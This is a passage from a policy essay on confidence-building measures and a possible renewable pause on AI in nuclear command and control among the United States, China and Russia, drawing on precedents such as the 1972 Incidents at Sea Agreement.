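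The centre also expects agreement to be easier on AI in the nuclear domain than on many other subjects. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that decides on its own to launch, though they have not formally renounced one. A pause could start there, but it would leave out a danger that Shanahan considers probably larger. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan worries that AI will speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe to be true, often through conventional systems that no nuclear agreement mentions. Governments have the most reason to keep these uses open because they are still working out how valuable they are.

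### Building confidence without limiting forces

Lonergan argues that people should judge the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, not as arms control. She sees the dialogue and incident channel as meant only to reduce the risk of accidental escalation, so the agreement can succeed even if neither side gives anything up. The two measures do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the countries, and neither government can verify or enforce anything.

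The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 shows what a trust-building measure can do. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not require either navy to give up ships or admit inspectors. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the navies kept using the agreement through the hostility of the early 1980s.

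The 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because crews could see violations for themselves, such as when another ship nearly rammed theirs. Both navies also did roughly the same thing in the same waters, so the rules restricted them about equally. Neither condition holds for AI in command posts. An American officer cannot see a Chinese warning system make a mistake, and would learn of it only if Beijing reported it.

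China has also been wary of this kind of arrangement. Chinese strategists have compared crisis rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, because they think the rules let American forces take more risks near China's coast. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident channel for AI would be little use if one side refused to answer for political reasons.

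### From a shared vocabulary to a short pause

The proposals differ on how far talks should go, but they fit a rough order, starting with steps that reveal almost nothing.

**Shared definitions.** The parties would write down what they mean by AI, human control and a decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan separates nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from the hardware and software that support it, and says that advanced AI makes this distinction more important than ever. The parties could usefully start there, because the 2024 affirmation covers only the exercise of authority, while most of the AI would be in the supporting systems. There is a precedent in the glossary of nuclear terms published in 2015 by a Chinese-led working group of the five permanent members of the Security Council. A common text would show that the governments were discussing the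 same thing, but it would not be evidence of how they behaved.

These talks could fail because the wrong people attended. In May 2024 American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign policy officials in Geneva to discuss AI, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation drifted into politics and trade. They advise sending senior officials and technical experts together, keeping export controls off the agenda, and exchanging good practice rather than trading concessions. Other American analysts want more. Paul Triolo has suggested that the governments define red lines, including for autonomous military escalation, and Chris McGuire favours modest limits on both countries' AI. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave red lines until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. That seems the right order for a pause, since the parties can't negotiate a limit on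 something they define differently.

**Notifications.** The incident channel could carry warnings about AI faults that might affect nuclear forces, and advance notice of exercises that use AI in nuclear roles. China accepted this kind of arrangement in a 2009 agreement with Russia on giving notice of missile launches. Regular messages would show that both sides kept records and that somebody answered. A year without reports could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that nobody was reporting faults. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have long exchanged hourly test messages, which at least show that the line works.

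The two governments are most likely to stall over the threshold for giving notice. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that they lack shared criteria for this, so one might mistake a technical fault for an attack. Sending a report could also be dangerous. If Beijing told Washington that its missile-warning software had failed, it would reveal when it was less able to detect an attack. The parties could agree to report such faults only after repairing them, which would help both sides learn from accidents but wouldn't calm a crisis while it was happening. The term "SI incident" might also exclude simple classifiers, the kind of AI most likely to be in a warning network.

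The next step could be the regular reports proposed by the Arms Control Association and by Su and colleagues at SIPRI. A series would be more useful than a single report, because a false account becomes harder to keep consistent over the years. Kimball also wants independent audits to check that armed forces follow good practice, but the audits are likely to stall first. Each government could accept auditors from its own country, but its rivals would have little reason to believe them.

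Specialists from the three countries could run joint tests in a mock command post with invented data and no link to any real network. They could try out the automated "firebreaks" on which Kimball wants technical talks. One team would hide forbidden connections while another searched for them. If the inspectors found 20 of 50, their detection rate would be 40%, with a plausible range of about 28% to 54%. Even this rough estimate would be better than the invented figures used so far to calculate whether restraint is worthwhile. The joint seismic experiments of the 1980s served a similar purpose for monitoring nuclear tests.

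A mock post would also give scientists practice in working together and show governments what inspectors would learn. It would not show that a real command post resembled the mock one. The tests could stall over visas, export controls, secrecy rules or fears that each side would use them to practise hiding things. Bessent's plan to compare methods for testing models is the closest item on the official agenda, though he was describing advanced models in general.

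**A short renewable pause.** The first pause could last a year and cover both AI with launch authority and language models that recommend nuclear strikes. It should renew automatically unless a party gives notice, so that nobody can plan around a known end date. Inspectors might trace the connections of a few launch terminals at sites the host had declared, while the rule on language models would rely on declarations and exercises. A successful year would show that the governments could tolerate routine visits and settle at least one ambiguous finding without a public quarrel, though it could not rule out AI hidden elsewhere.

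A pause could begin without a treaty if each government adopted matching rules for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander's reading of the 2024 affirmation suggests that this would be the easiest form to agree on. It would also be the easiest to abandon, since a government could change its rules without breaking a promise to its rival. A negotiated pause would be harder to abandon, but Beijing might refuse the visits, Moscow might insist on adding missile defence, and an American president might think it would slow a race he wanted to win. Washington and Beijing could start without Moscow, because they already have an AI dialogue. But Russia is the only one of the three with a known system for semi-automatic retaliation, called Perimeter, and a pause without Russia would not cover it.
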